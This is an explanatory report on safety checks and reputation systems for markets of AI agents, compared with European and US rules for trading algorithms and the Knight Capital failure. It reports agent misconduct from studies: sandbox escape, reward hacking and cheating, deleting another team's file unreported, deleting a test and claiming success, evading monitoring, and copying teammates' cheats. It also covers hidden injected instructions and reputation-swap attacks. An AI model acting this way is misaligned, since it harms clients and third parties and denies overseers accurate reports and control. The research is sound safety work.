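# Safety checks before entry and reputation systems in markets of AI agents

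## How markets of AI agents work and why trust is a problem in them

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that takes actions such as buying or selling without a person approving each one. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In an agent market, agents trade as buyers, sellers or both, often with counterparts they have never met. Such markets can use two kinds of safeguard. An entry check requires a participant to pass a test or provide proof of its identity, competence or safety before it can trade. A reputation system collects reports on past dealings and shows a summary to future counterparts, as eBay does with its feedback score.

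*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a typical deal. A planning agent with a budget has a contract to review. It splits up the job and finds, in a public directory, an agent that advertises skill in summarising indemnification clauses, the parts of a contract that settle who covers whose losses. The hired agent returns a tidy summary within seconds, and the planner puts it into its final document. The summary is wrong because the hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses which party covers which. There is no error message or delay to alert the planner. If the fee was due up front, the planner has paid for a mistake that it could have found only by working through the clauses itself, the work it hired the agent to do. The deal is a harmful transaction, meaning one that cheats a party, gives it something worse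 than the seller promised, or damages it in some other way.

Agents still trade little, though the amounts are growing fast. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running tally from Forter, a company that sells fraud protection to shops, put agent orders at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is that large mostly because agents placed so few orders in 2025.

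Those agents were buying from ordinary shops. The best public record of payments between programs comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, totaling about $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each on average. Hodge then excluded addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.62 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The range is wide because payments by agents and by scheduled scripts look the same in the records. It may also be too low, because Hodge counted any payer that kept repeating one price as a script.

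Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

### Adverse selection

The planner's problem is an old one in economics. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed it using used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a bad one (a "lemon") but the buyer does not. In explaining why Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described the article as probably the most important in its field.

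Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner will sell for $8,000 or more. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer, and its owner will sell for $3,000 or more. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would sell. They can't, so a sensible buyer will offer at most the average value, $7,000, and the owners of good cars won't sell. Buyers work out that only lemons remain and offer $4,000 at most. Each good car that goes unsold loses the buyer and seller a combined gain of $2,000. If at least two-thirds of the cars were good, the average value would be $8,000 or more, and the owners of good cars would stay in the market. With many grades of quality, the market shrinks in steps, as the best sellers leave, the average value drops, and the next best sellers leave too.

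Adverse selection occurs when bad participants enter a market and good ones leave because counterparts cannot tell them apart. Mittal argues that agent markets have the same structure. The protocols that agents use to find one another, such as Google's Agent2Agent, have fields for how to call a skill but not for how often it works, so a careful provider and one that overstates its reliability can post identical listings. Unlike the quality of a used car, an agent's reliability can be improved if its provider pays for a better model or more checking. But if clients pay all providers the same, the provider earns nothing back from that spending.

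Mittal ran a small simulation of this. In each round, providers chose whether to pay to be right 92% of the time instead of 55%. Half paid at the start, but almost none did within a few rounds. When Mittal made faking competence cost 1.5 times what the faker could gain from it, 58% of providers kept paying for reliability. The simulation used no language models and Mittal chose the accuracy rates, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. Reliability matters more when agents hire agents who hire other agents, because three in a row that are each right 85% of the time are all right only about 61% of the time.

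The model assumes that each provider knows its own quality, as a car owner does. This is doubtful, since Mittal also holds that language models often overstate their skills in good faith. Making faking harder deters only a provider that knows it is faking. If a provider is honestly mistaken about its skills, a test has to expose the error.

### Moral hazard

A provider that can do good work may still choose not to when nobody observes its conduct before payment, a problem called moral hazard. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) identifies two choices the client cannot see: which model the agent calls and how much effort it spends verifying the answer. Both the model and the verification cost money. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, models a marketplace where a hired agent can return an approximation that takes less computation than the work the client ordered.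 Clients that cannot verify the result never notice the substitution, and even verification misses some cases.

Suppose a job pays $10. Doing it properly costs the provider $4 in model calls, while doing it carelessly costs 50 cents, so skimping earns an extra $3.50. In a single deal between strangers, nothing offsets that gain. A provider that expects more work, however, risks losing it. If there is a one in ten chance that the client notices and tells everyone else, skimping loses money on average once the provider's future business is worth more than $35. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* relies on the same mechanism, in which the threat of losing later income can make costly verification worthwhile for an agent.

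An entry check deals mainly with adverse selection, because it controls which providers get in. Mittal describes two ways to run one. The client can set a task whose answer it already knows, or an independent party can test the provider once and issue a certificate that the provider can show to every client. How well this sorts providers depends on what the test measures. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which some bad AI systems match the good ones on measured accuracy and do worse only on cases unlike those they learned from, so an accuracy test would let them in. An entry check also does little about moral hazard, since a provider can take the test with its best model and then serve clients with its cheapest.

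A reputation score gives agents a reason to behave well, because bad work on one job can lose them later ones. It also helps screen out bad agents, as an entry check does. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) treats reputation as both a discipline on agents and a source of information for employers. Once enough clients have had a bad experience with an agent, its low score leads others to avoid it, and it stops getting work. An entry check can also affect conduct, since a certificate that its issuer can withdraw gives the holder a reason to keep behaving well. But a new agent has no record to score, so the paper expects adverse selection to hit new agents hardest.

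### How an agent differs from a human trader

Human sellers present both problems as well. With agents, the link between a record and whoever will do the next job is weaker.

Unlike a human seller, an AI agent can keep its name and reputation while its operator replaces the model behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an attack in which an operator registers a valid identity, builds up a high reputation, then secretly swaps in a malicious model. Mittal points out that an ordinary model change behind an unchanged listing can also make a service worse from one week to the next. Replacing the model invalidates a certificate as much as a reputation score, because the model that passed the test is no longer the one running. Mittal proposes giving certificates an expiry date and cancelling them whenever the model version changes, but cancellation works only if someone learns of the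 change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes watching for behaviour that does not fit the model on record. Older reputation methods offer little help because, as *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes, they assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replaced code.

An operator can also copy an agent as often as it likes, and all the copies share the same flaws. Asking a second agent for its opinion helps less than it seems to, because models with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs. Copying also makes it easy to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities at once, for example to rate itself.

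Speed is another problem. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time. An agent that closes 1,000 deals an hour and draws its first complaint after a day will have closed 24,000 deals with a clean record. Banks' usual alarms are also poorly suited to agents. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to trigger most limits on value and too numerous for most limits on number, and that no human approves them as they are made.

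When something goes wrong, the client may not know whom to pursue. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, focuses on this problem in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He argues that a merchant or bank needs to confirm what is on the other end of a transaction and whom it is acting for. Public registries such as ERC-8004 let people declare which agent addresses they own, but Hodge found that most participants do not, and that nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

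An agent whose principal nobody can find is cheap to abandon. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the decision. An agent's reputation brings it a volume of business, v. If it stays honest, it earns a fee, f, on each dollar. If it cheats, it pockets a share, θ, of the money in its hands and pays a fixed cost, R, to start afresh. It may also have put up a stake, money that it deposits in advance and forfeits on proven misconduct; call that s for each dollar of business. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work and of tying up the stake, cheating beats honesty in that period by

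(θ − f − s) × v − R.

If an agent earns a 5% fee, can steal 60% of the business it handles, pays $200 to restart after cheating and has posted no stake, it would lose $145 by cheating on $100 of business but gain $5,300 by cheating on $10,000. A good reputation brings in more business and so can make theft profitable, which is why Gatta and colleagues regard reputation as a temptation as well as a discipline. The larger agent also gives up $500 in fees each period while it rebuilds its reputation, so it comes out ahead by stealing if it can rebuild within ten periods. A stake of 40% of the business handled cuts the gain to $1,300, less than three periods' fees. It also ties up honest agents' money, and in the model that can lower the effort they put into their work.

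In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the client accepts the goods or work. This protects against a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing. It would not have helped the planner with its contract, because the planner would have accepted the wrong summary and released the fee.

### Two questions for any safeguard

Does the safeguard separate good participants from bad? And does it reduce harmful transactions, or does it only change prices and sales?

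A trust mechanism can work in one respect and fail in another. A certificate might sort providers accurately but change nothing because clients ignore it. Escrow can prevent losses without revealing anything about who is honest. Prices are the easiest thing to observe, and most research on online marketplaces has looked at whether well-rated sellers charge more and sell more. A higher price is evidence that buyers believe the rating, but it doesn't show that the rating is accurate, because buyers would pay the same premium for a rating they didn't know the seller had bought.

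To measure harm, researchers have to compare the number of bad deals with and without the safeguard. The result depends on what they count as a bad deal: a complaint, a refund, a low rating, or a fault found by an independent check. These measures may give very different results in markets of agents. The planning agent in Mittal's example had not detected a problem, so it would have had no reason to complain, request a refund or leave a low rating.

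## A proposal to certify agents before they may trade

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that agents trade only inside a controlled market and meet a list of safety requirements before they enter. The proposal addresses the risk that artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of less capable agents that hire one another for the skills each lacks. No single laboratory would have built such a system, so none could test it before release. The requirements would apply equally well to a lower-stakes market, where the worst outcome is a badly done contract review.

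The scheme has four layers: the rules of the market, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring while agents trade, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough, but they think the combination could be if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. The entry conditions come from the first two layers.

### The entry conditions

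Each agent would register a public key in a central directory and sign its messages with a matching secret key. Anyone could check the signature against the public key, so an impostor would have to steal the secret one. The market would also have to verify the person or company that legally owns the agent before letting it enter, and the same rule would apply to any agents it creates.

The agent would then need to be certified as robust against adversarial inputs, meaning text or data crafted to make an AI misbehave. For example, a product listing might contain a hidden instruction to pay the seller twice. The paper calls for common standards but leaves others to decide on the test and the pass mark.

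Authorised overseers must be able to stop a single action or the whole agent. This is harder when the agent has hired others, because the stop must reach all the work it has handed out. The market must therefore keep track of every subtask. The paper also calls for a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to be a mistake.

Finally, each agent would run in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and could act on the market only after passing local safety checks. Tomašev and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to strictly contain an individual agent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

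Agents would have to renew their certificates periodically as tests improve. If testers found a new vulnerability, the market could halt trading while developers fixed it and the affected agents retook the test. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to have sound goals and leave a trail of decisions that auditors can follow. But they accept that methods for reading a model's inner workings cannot yet replace tests of behaviour, so a certificate would have to rest mainly on such tests. The scheme is a research agenda, and they report no trial of it and say that many of the measures still need development.

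### Identity checks and conduct checks

An identity check establishes who is behind an agent, and an authorisation check establishes what its principal has allowed it to do. Knowing who is behind an agent is no evidence of how it behaves. That requires a separate conduct check, which tests, for instance, whether the agent cheats on its work or obeys a malicious instruction.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also compares identity to number plates and separates it from certification. It uses the term "identity binding" for verifying a legal person and linking that person to an agent. Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use. Others can verify these claims, and the issuer can revoke them. The owner's name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if, say, a client took legal action.

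An agent can carry this information in an ID. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance, roughly one running copy with its own user and history. Two copies of a model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. A client has to guard against somebody altering the ID in transit, forging one in an issuer's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two, but preventing the third requires linking the ID to what the agent sends. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended only limited experiments and wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how often they could make requests, whereas the DeepMind scheme would shut those agents out.

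Several schemes under way in 2026 check identity and authorisation, often under the name "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run. In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced plans for an Agent Name Service built on the system that directs web addresses to the right servers. CIO Dive reports that the service will let others verify whom an agent represents, what it may do, and whether its code and operating history remain unchanged. Payment schemes concentrate on authorisation. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Shikiar calls for proof that a person approved an agent's actions, within limits the person set and can withdraw. The article cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as early contributions.

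*AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) shows the limit of these checks with an example. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the Agent Name Service. In the example, a supplier buys the agent that a company uses to choose between suppliers. The software and web address stay the same, but the supplier nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's products. A register of owners would reveal the sale, but somebody would still have to test the recommendations to find the bias. The agent that muddled the indemnification clauses could also pass every identity check, since it might have a real owner, valid permissions and unaltered code.

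Valid credentials can make an attack worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a later DeepMind paper on how agents hand work to one another, warns that an outsider can trick an agent into misusing its legitimate permissions. This is a reason to test an agent's robustness even when its owner is fully trusted.

### What a screening test achieves

How much a conduct test helps depends on how often it errs and how many harmful agents apply. Suppose 1,000 agents apply to a market and 50 of them are harmful. If the test wrongly fails 5% of the 950 good agents, it rejects about 48 of them and admits the other 902.

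| Test | Harmful agents admitted | Good agents admitted | Harmful share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Catches 20% of harmful agents | 40 | 902 | 4.2% |
| Catches 80% of harmful agents | 10 | 902 | 1.1% |

More generally, if a share b of applicants is harmful, and the test catches a share d of those and wrongly fails a share f of the good ones, the harmful share of those admitted is

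b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The weak test barely changes the market, yet it rejects as many good agents as the strong one. Of the roughly 58 agents it rejects, 48 are good. Even with the strong test, more than half of the rejected agents are good. That share is higher when harmful agents are rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 agents were harmful, the strong test would stop 4 of them but also reject about 50 good ones.

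These figures assume that everyone applies once. If a harmful agent that fails can reapply under a new name, and its chance of being caught is 80% each time, it has about a two in three chance of getting in within five tries. About 34 of the 50 harmful agents would then be in the market. Nearly all the good agents would get in as well, so about 3.4% of the agents in the market would be harmful, not much better than with the weak test. A conduct test therefore needs to be paired with an identity check that shows when the same owner is applying again. An owner could still get around this by setting up a new company for each attempt, but that would cost money.

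The share of agents that are harmful can also differ from the share of deals they make. If each of the ten harmful agents that pass the strong test closes ten times as many deals as a good agent, they will account for one deal in ten.

### Why safer agents may lose out

An agent that checks its work and screens incoming messages for attacks uses more computing power and takes longer to answer. Tomašev and colleagues fear that such agents will lose business to faster, cheaper ones that skip the checks. This is Akerlof's problem again, because buyers cannot see how safe an agent is. To address it, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the certificate should earn its holder a higher price.

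Whether the higher price covers the cost depends on the test. Suppose that hiring a harmful agent costs the client $20 a job on average, and that all agents do the same number of jobs. A client who hires at random from the 1,000 applicants expects to lose $1 a job. Hiring only agents that passed the strong test cuts the expected loss to 22 cents, so the certificate is worth up to 78 cents a job. With the weak test, the expected loss is 85 cents and the certificate is worth at most 15 cents. If careful checking adds 30 cents a job to a good agent's costs, the higher price can cover it only with the strong test.

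Clients would struggle to work out these amounts. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. The price also leaves out harm to third parties. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else, but its client has little reason to pay for a tidier one. The paper suggests charging such an agent a fee that rises with the amount of repetition.

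*Intelligent AI Delegation* relies less on the client's willingness to pay. It warns that safety could become a luxury good, with poorer clients left to hire unchecked agents. It calls for safety floors, which are compulsory checks for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions or handling health data. No agent could skip these checks to undercut its rivals. A floor works even if clients never look at a certificate, but one that applies too widely can price small jobs out of the market. The 30-cent check in the example would cost more than the average payment between programs that Hodge traced.

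Tomašev and colleagues suggest that licensed private auditors and insurers could compete to issue the certificates. An insurer would have its own money at risk, and if the market admitted only insured agents, its refusal to cover an agent would keep that agent out.

### Whether tests can tell agents apart

All of this assumes that a test can distinguish agents by how they behave. In 2026 several groups published relevant tests, mostly of the models that agents run on. Many are designed to detect reward hacking, in which an AI passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. A hired agent that does this delivers work that passes the client's inspection but isn't what the client ordered.

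The clearest evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

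Cheating rates varied widely across 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate and almost 80 times the lowest.

A test can clearly tell those two apart, but it is less useful near a pass mark. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a market that admitted only models with a rate below 5% could not be confident that this model qualified. More runs would narrow the range but make each certificate more expensive.

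*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also found differences between models, though smaller ones. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that grades the work. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test. Rankings also change with the kind of failure being tested. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than the leading models on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. A market operator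 who wants agents that are both honest and hard to hijack therefore has to test for both.

Testers must also be able to recognise cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It has another language model read the record of each run, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because that model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat whose use a program can detect.

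These results are encouraging for certification, but they are not enough to certify a trader. They don't measure how often the same models would cheat a trading partner. They also cover only the model, while a client deals with a model plus the instructions and tools that an operator has given it. The seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strict pass mark could leave the market dependent on very few suppliers, and many agents would then share the same flaws.

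### What can go wrong after an agent passes

An agent may behave better when it recognises a test than it does at work, so a market could also monitor its ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. One agent, asked to convert a set of software tests, deleted one it could not convert and reported the job complete. Tomašev and colleagues also propose keeping the market's monitoring measures secret and changing them over time, because agents could learn to stay just under a fixed limit. Monitoring real work requires access to agents' records, which clients may be reluctant to share when they contain prices or contracts.

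A second objection is that an agent's model can change after certification, as Mittal warned. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5, so a certificate for one would be a poor guide to the other. Newer models are not always safer. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

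Periodic recertification catches such changes late. If certificates last 90 days, an operator who swaps the model the day after the test has 89 days before the next one. Checking the software at each deal is better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes running sensitive work in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to an outsider which program it has loaded. The client compares that proof with the version on the certificate before sending any data. This works best when the model runs inside the protected environment. If the certified program instead sends questions to a model on another company's servers, that model can change while the program stays the same.

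The hardest objection is that agents that each pass a safety check alone may still do harm in combination. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that somebody can split a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, so that no agent has reason to refuse its part. Agents can also learn misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

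The tasks in these experiments were not trades, but the result weakens the case for certifying agents by testing them one at a time. The DeepMind reply is to test groups of agents as well. No market could test every group, since 900 agents form more than 400,000 pairs and about 121 million groups of three. But a market could test each applicant alongside a cheating partner, which Vaid's results suggest would reveal much more than testing the applicant alone. It could also limit who sees records of past cheating. Tomašev and colleagues already want to restrict incident records to vetted overseers and monitoring systems so that nobody can exploit them, and Vaid's work adds a reason to keep them from other agents.

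The paper relies on monitoring and circuit breakers to handle what the tests miss. Circuit breakers are automatic rules that slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal. Financial exchanges have long used them, and also require trading algorithms to be tested before they connect. A circuit breaker can limit the damage from a bad combination of agents, but only after the agents have started trading.

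### Limits on new agents

Because some harmful agents will pass any realistic test, a market can also restrict what newcomers may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls this graduated authority. Agents that have earned little trust face a cap on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention. An agent with a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation score could get standing permission for routine jobs that are easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would need permission for each task, sometimes with a person's approval. If its score suddenly fell, the system would immediately cancel its permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents.

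Suppose the market limits a new agent to 20 deals of at most $50 each before a review. The ten harmful agents that got past the strong test could then take at most $1,000 each, or $10,000 in all. Without a cap, one of them might take that much in a single deal. The limit has to apply to the legal owner, because an owner with 100 agents would otherwise have 100 allowances. It also restricts the 902 good agents, which can't take large jobs until they have completed enough small ones.

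A patient cheat can also work towards getting a cap lifted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If a hundred flawless $10 jobs lifted the cap, the agent would gain access to large sums without having shown how it handles them. Gatta and colleagues modelled the temptation this creates. A market could raise the cap in smaller steps and count only jobs of similar size and difficulty. For high-consequence tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would also require a stake, so that an agent with a long record still has money to lose.

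## Trading algorithms: tests required before entering an exchange

Financial exchanges already admit programs that trade without a person approving each order, and the law sets conditions for their entry. These trading algorithms determine details such as an order's timing, price and number of shares. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

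The rules are mainly meant to prevent disorderly trading, for example when a faulty program floods the market with unintended orders. They also require firms to monitor for market manipulation. One ordinary share in a company is as good as another, so buyers on an exchange do not face the planner's problem with its contract summary.

### What a firm must do first

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets trading firms' duties. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The rules cover any algorithm whose orders reach the market automatically, but the testing duties don't apply to algorithms that only pick investments for people to trade by hand.

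Before releasing a new algorithm, the firm must set out how it will develop and test it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in a stressed market. The firm runs them on a system separate from the one it trades on. It can use its own test system or one that an exchange or vendor provides, but it remains responsible for the testing either way.

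The algorithm must also pass a conformance test, which checks that it processes the exchange's data correctly and interacts as intended with the matching logic, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. The test covers only basic functions, so an algorithm with a disastrous strategy could pass it.

A person chosen by senior management then authorises the release. Before the release, the firm must cap the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. These caps resemble the limits on new agents in the DeepMind proposals, except that the firm sets them itself. They apply even to an algorithm that has already worked well on another exchange.

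A firm must test its algorithm again after a substantial update. It must also record who made each material change, who approved it, when it was made and what it altered.

### Limits on orders and the kill function

Once the algorithm is trading, each order must pass automatic controls before it leaves the firm. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range. Other limits block unusually large orders and cap the number of messages the firm can send. A throttle disables the system after a strategy repeats a set number of times, and a designated employee must turn it back on.

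The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To cancel only the faulty ones, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Cancelling orders cannot undo completed trades, so a fast algorithm may do most of its damage before anyone uses the kill function. The trader in charge and an independent risk team therefore both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds.

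Every year the firm assesses its own compliance and tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

### What the exchange checks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers exchanges and other trading venues. An exchange must assess each firm that applies for membership, including its controls and the qualifications of its key staff. It repeats the assessment each year, concentrating on the members that pose the most risk, and can suspend or expel those that break its conditions. It also has its own price collars, size limits and kill function, and caps the number of orders each member can send per second.

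Members must use the exchange's facilities for the conformance test. The more important test checks whether an algorithm might cause disorder. For this one, members only have to certify that they have done the testing and explain how. The exchange must offer a simulator or dummy securities for the disorder test, but members don't have to use them, and the exchange doesn't have to check whether the method was adequate or what the result was.

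The US rule emphasizes limits during trading even more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must have exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer's program cannot raise its own limits.

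The rule requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. It does not require a test of each algorithm or the exchange's approval. The certification is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to the *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. FINRA also requires people who design trading algorithms to register.

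### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how Knight's systems failed while Rule 15c3-5 was in force.

To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, Knight wrote new code for its router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

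In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the other seven worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

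In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

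| What went wrong | Check that was missing | When it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the counter broke Power Peg | A retest after the change | Before trading |
| The new code was missing from one server | A second person to review the installation | Before trading |
| Nobody acted on 97 automatic emails about Power Peg | Alerts that staff had to follow up | Before the market opened |
| The router kept trading for customers whose orders were complete | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | During trading |
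| Unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit | A link between the limit and an automatic block | During trading |
| The router stayed connected while staff looked for the fault | Instructions on when to disconnect it | During trading |

A test of the new algorithm alone would probably have missed the problem, because the new code worked. The fault was in old code on a server that Knight believed it had updated. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. Mittal warns of a similar problem with AI agents, where the model doing the work may not be the one that passed the test.

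An automatic block at the account's $2 million limit could have stopped Knight's faulty trading within seconds. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. If these built up at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed $2 million almost at once. Knight had a working price limit, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

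The case also shows that a firm's own certificate may be poor evidence that it complies. Knight's chief executive had signed one five months earlier. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He believed he was certifying full compliance, and the eight senior employees whose statements he relied on believed that Knight did comply. A larger penalty for lying would not have helped, since they were honestly mistaken. Knight also had a financial reason to be careful, as its trading loss was 38 times the fine. It had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data to quote live prices, but it fixed that problem without reviewing its general protection against mistaken orders.

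### Whether the rules have reduced disorder

Recent reports from supervisors contain little evidence on how many disruptions the rules have prevented. They mostly examine whether firms follow the rules, which is easier to check.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations. Self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review, but some skipped parts of the rules entirely. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator used attestations,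 which are formal statements from firms, to make sure that two of the firms improved.

ESMA and national regulators carried out a similar exercise in 2024, after a flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built controls into their trading, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

The Nordic crash happened while the EU rules were in force, so the rules do not prevent every disruption. But neither that crash nor Knight's failure shows that the rules have no effect, because mistaken orders that a limit blocks do not make the news. ESMA now expects firms to count how often their controls are triggered. If firms also recorded how many blocked orders were mistakes, regulators would have a rough measure of the harm prevented.

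The evidence is stronger for particular limits than for the rules as a whole. Knight's records show an error that an automatic block would have cut short. To guard against the same kind of error, ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing recommends that when an algorithm splits an order, the firm check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original.

### Trading programs that learn

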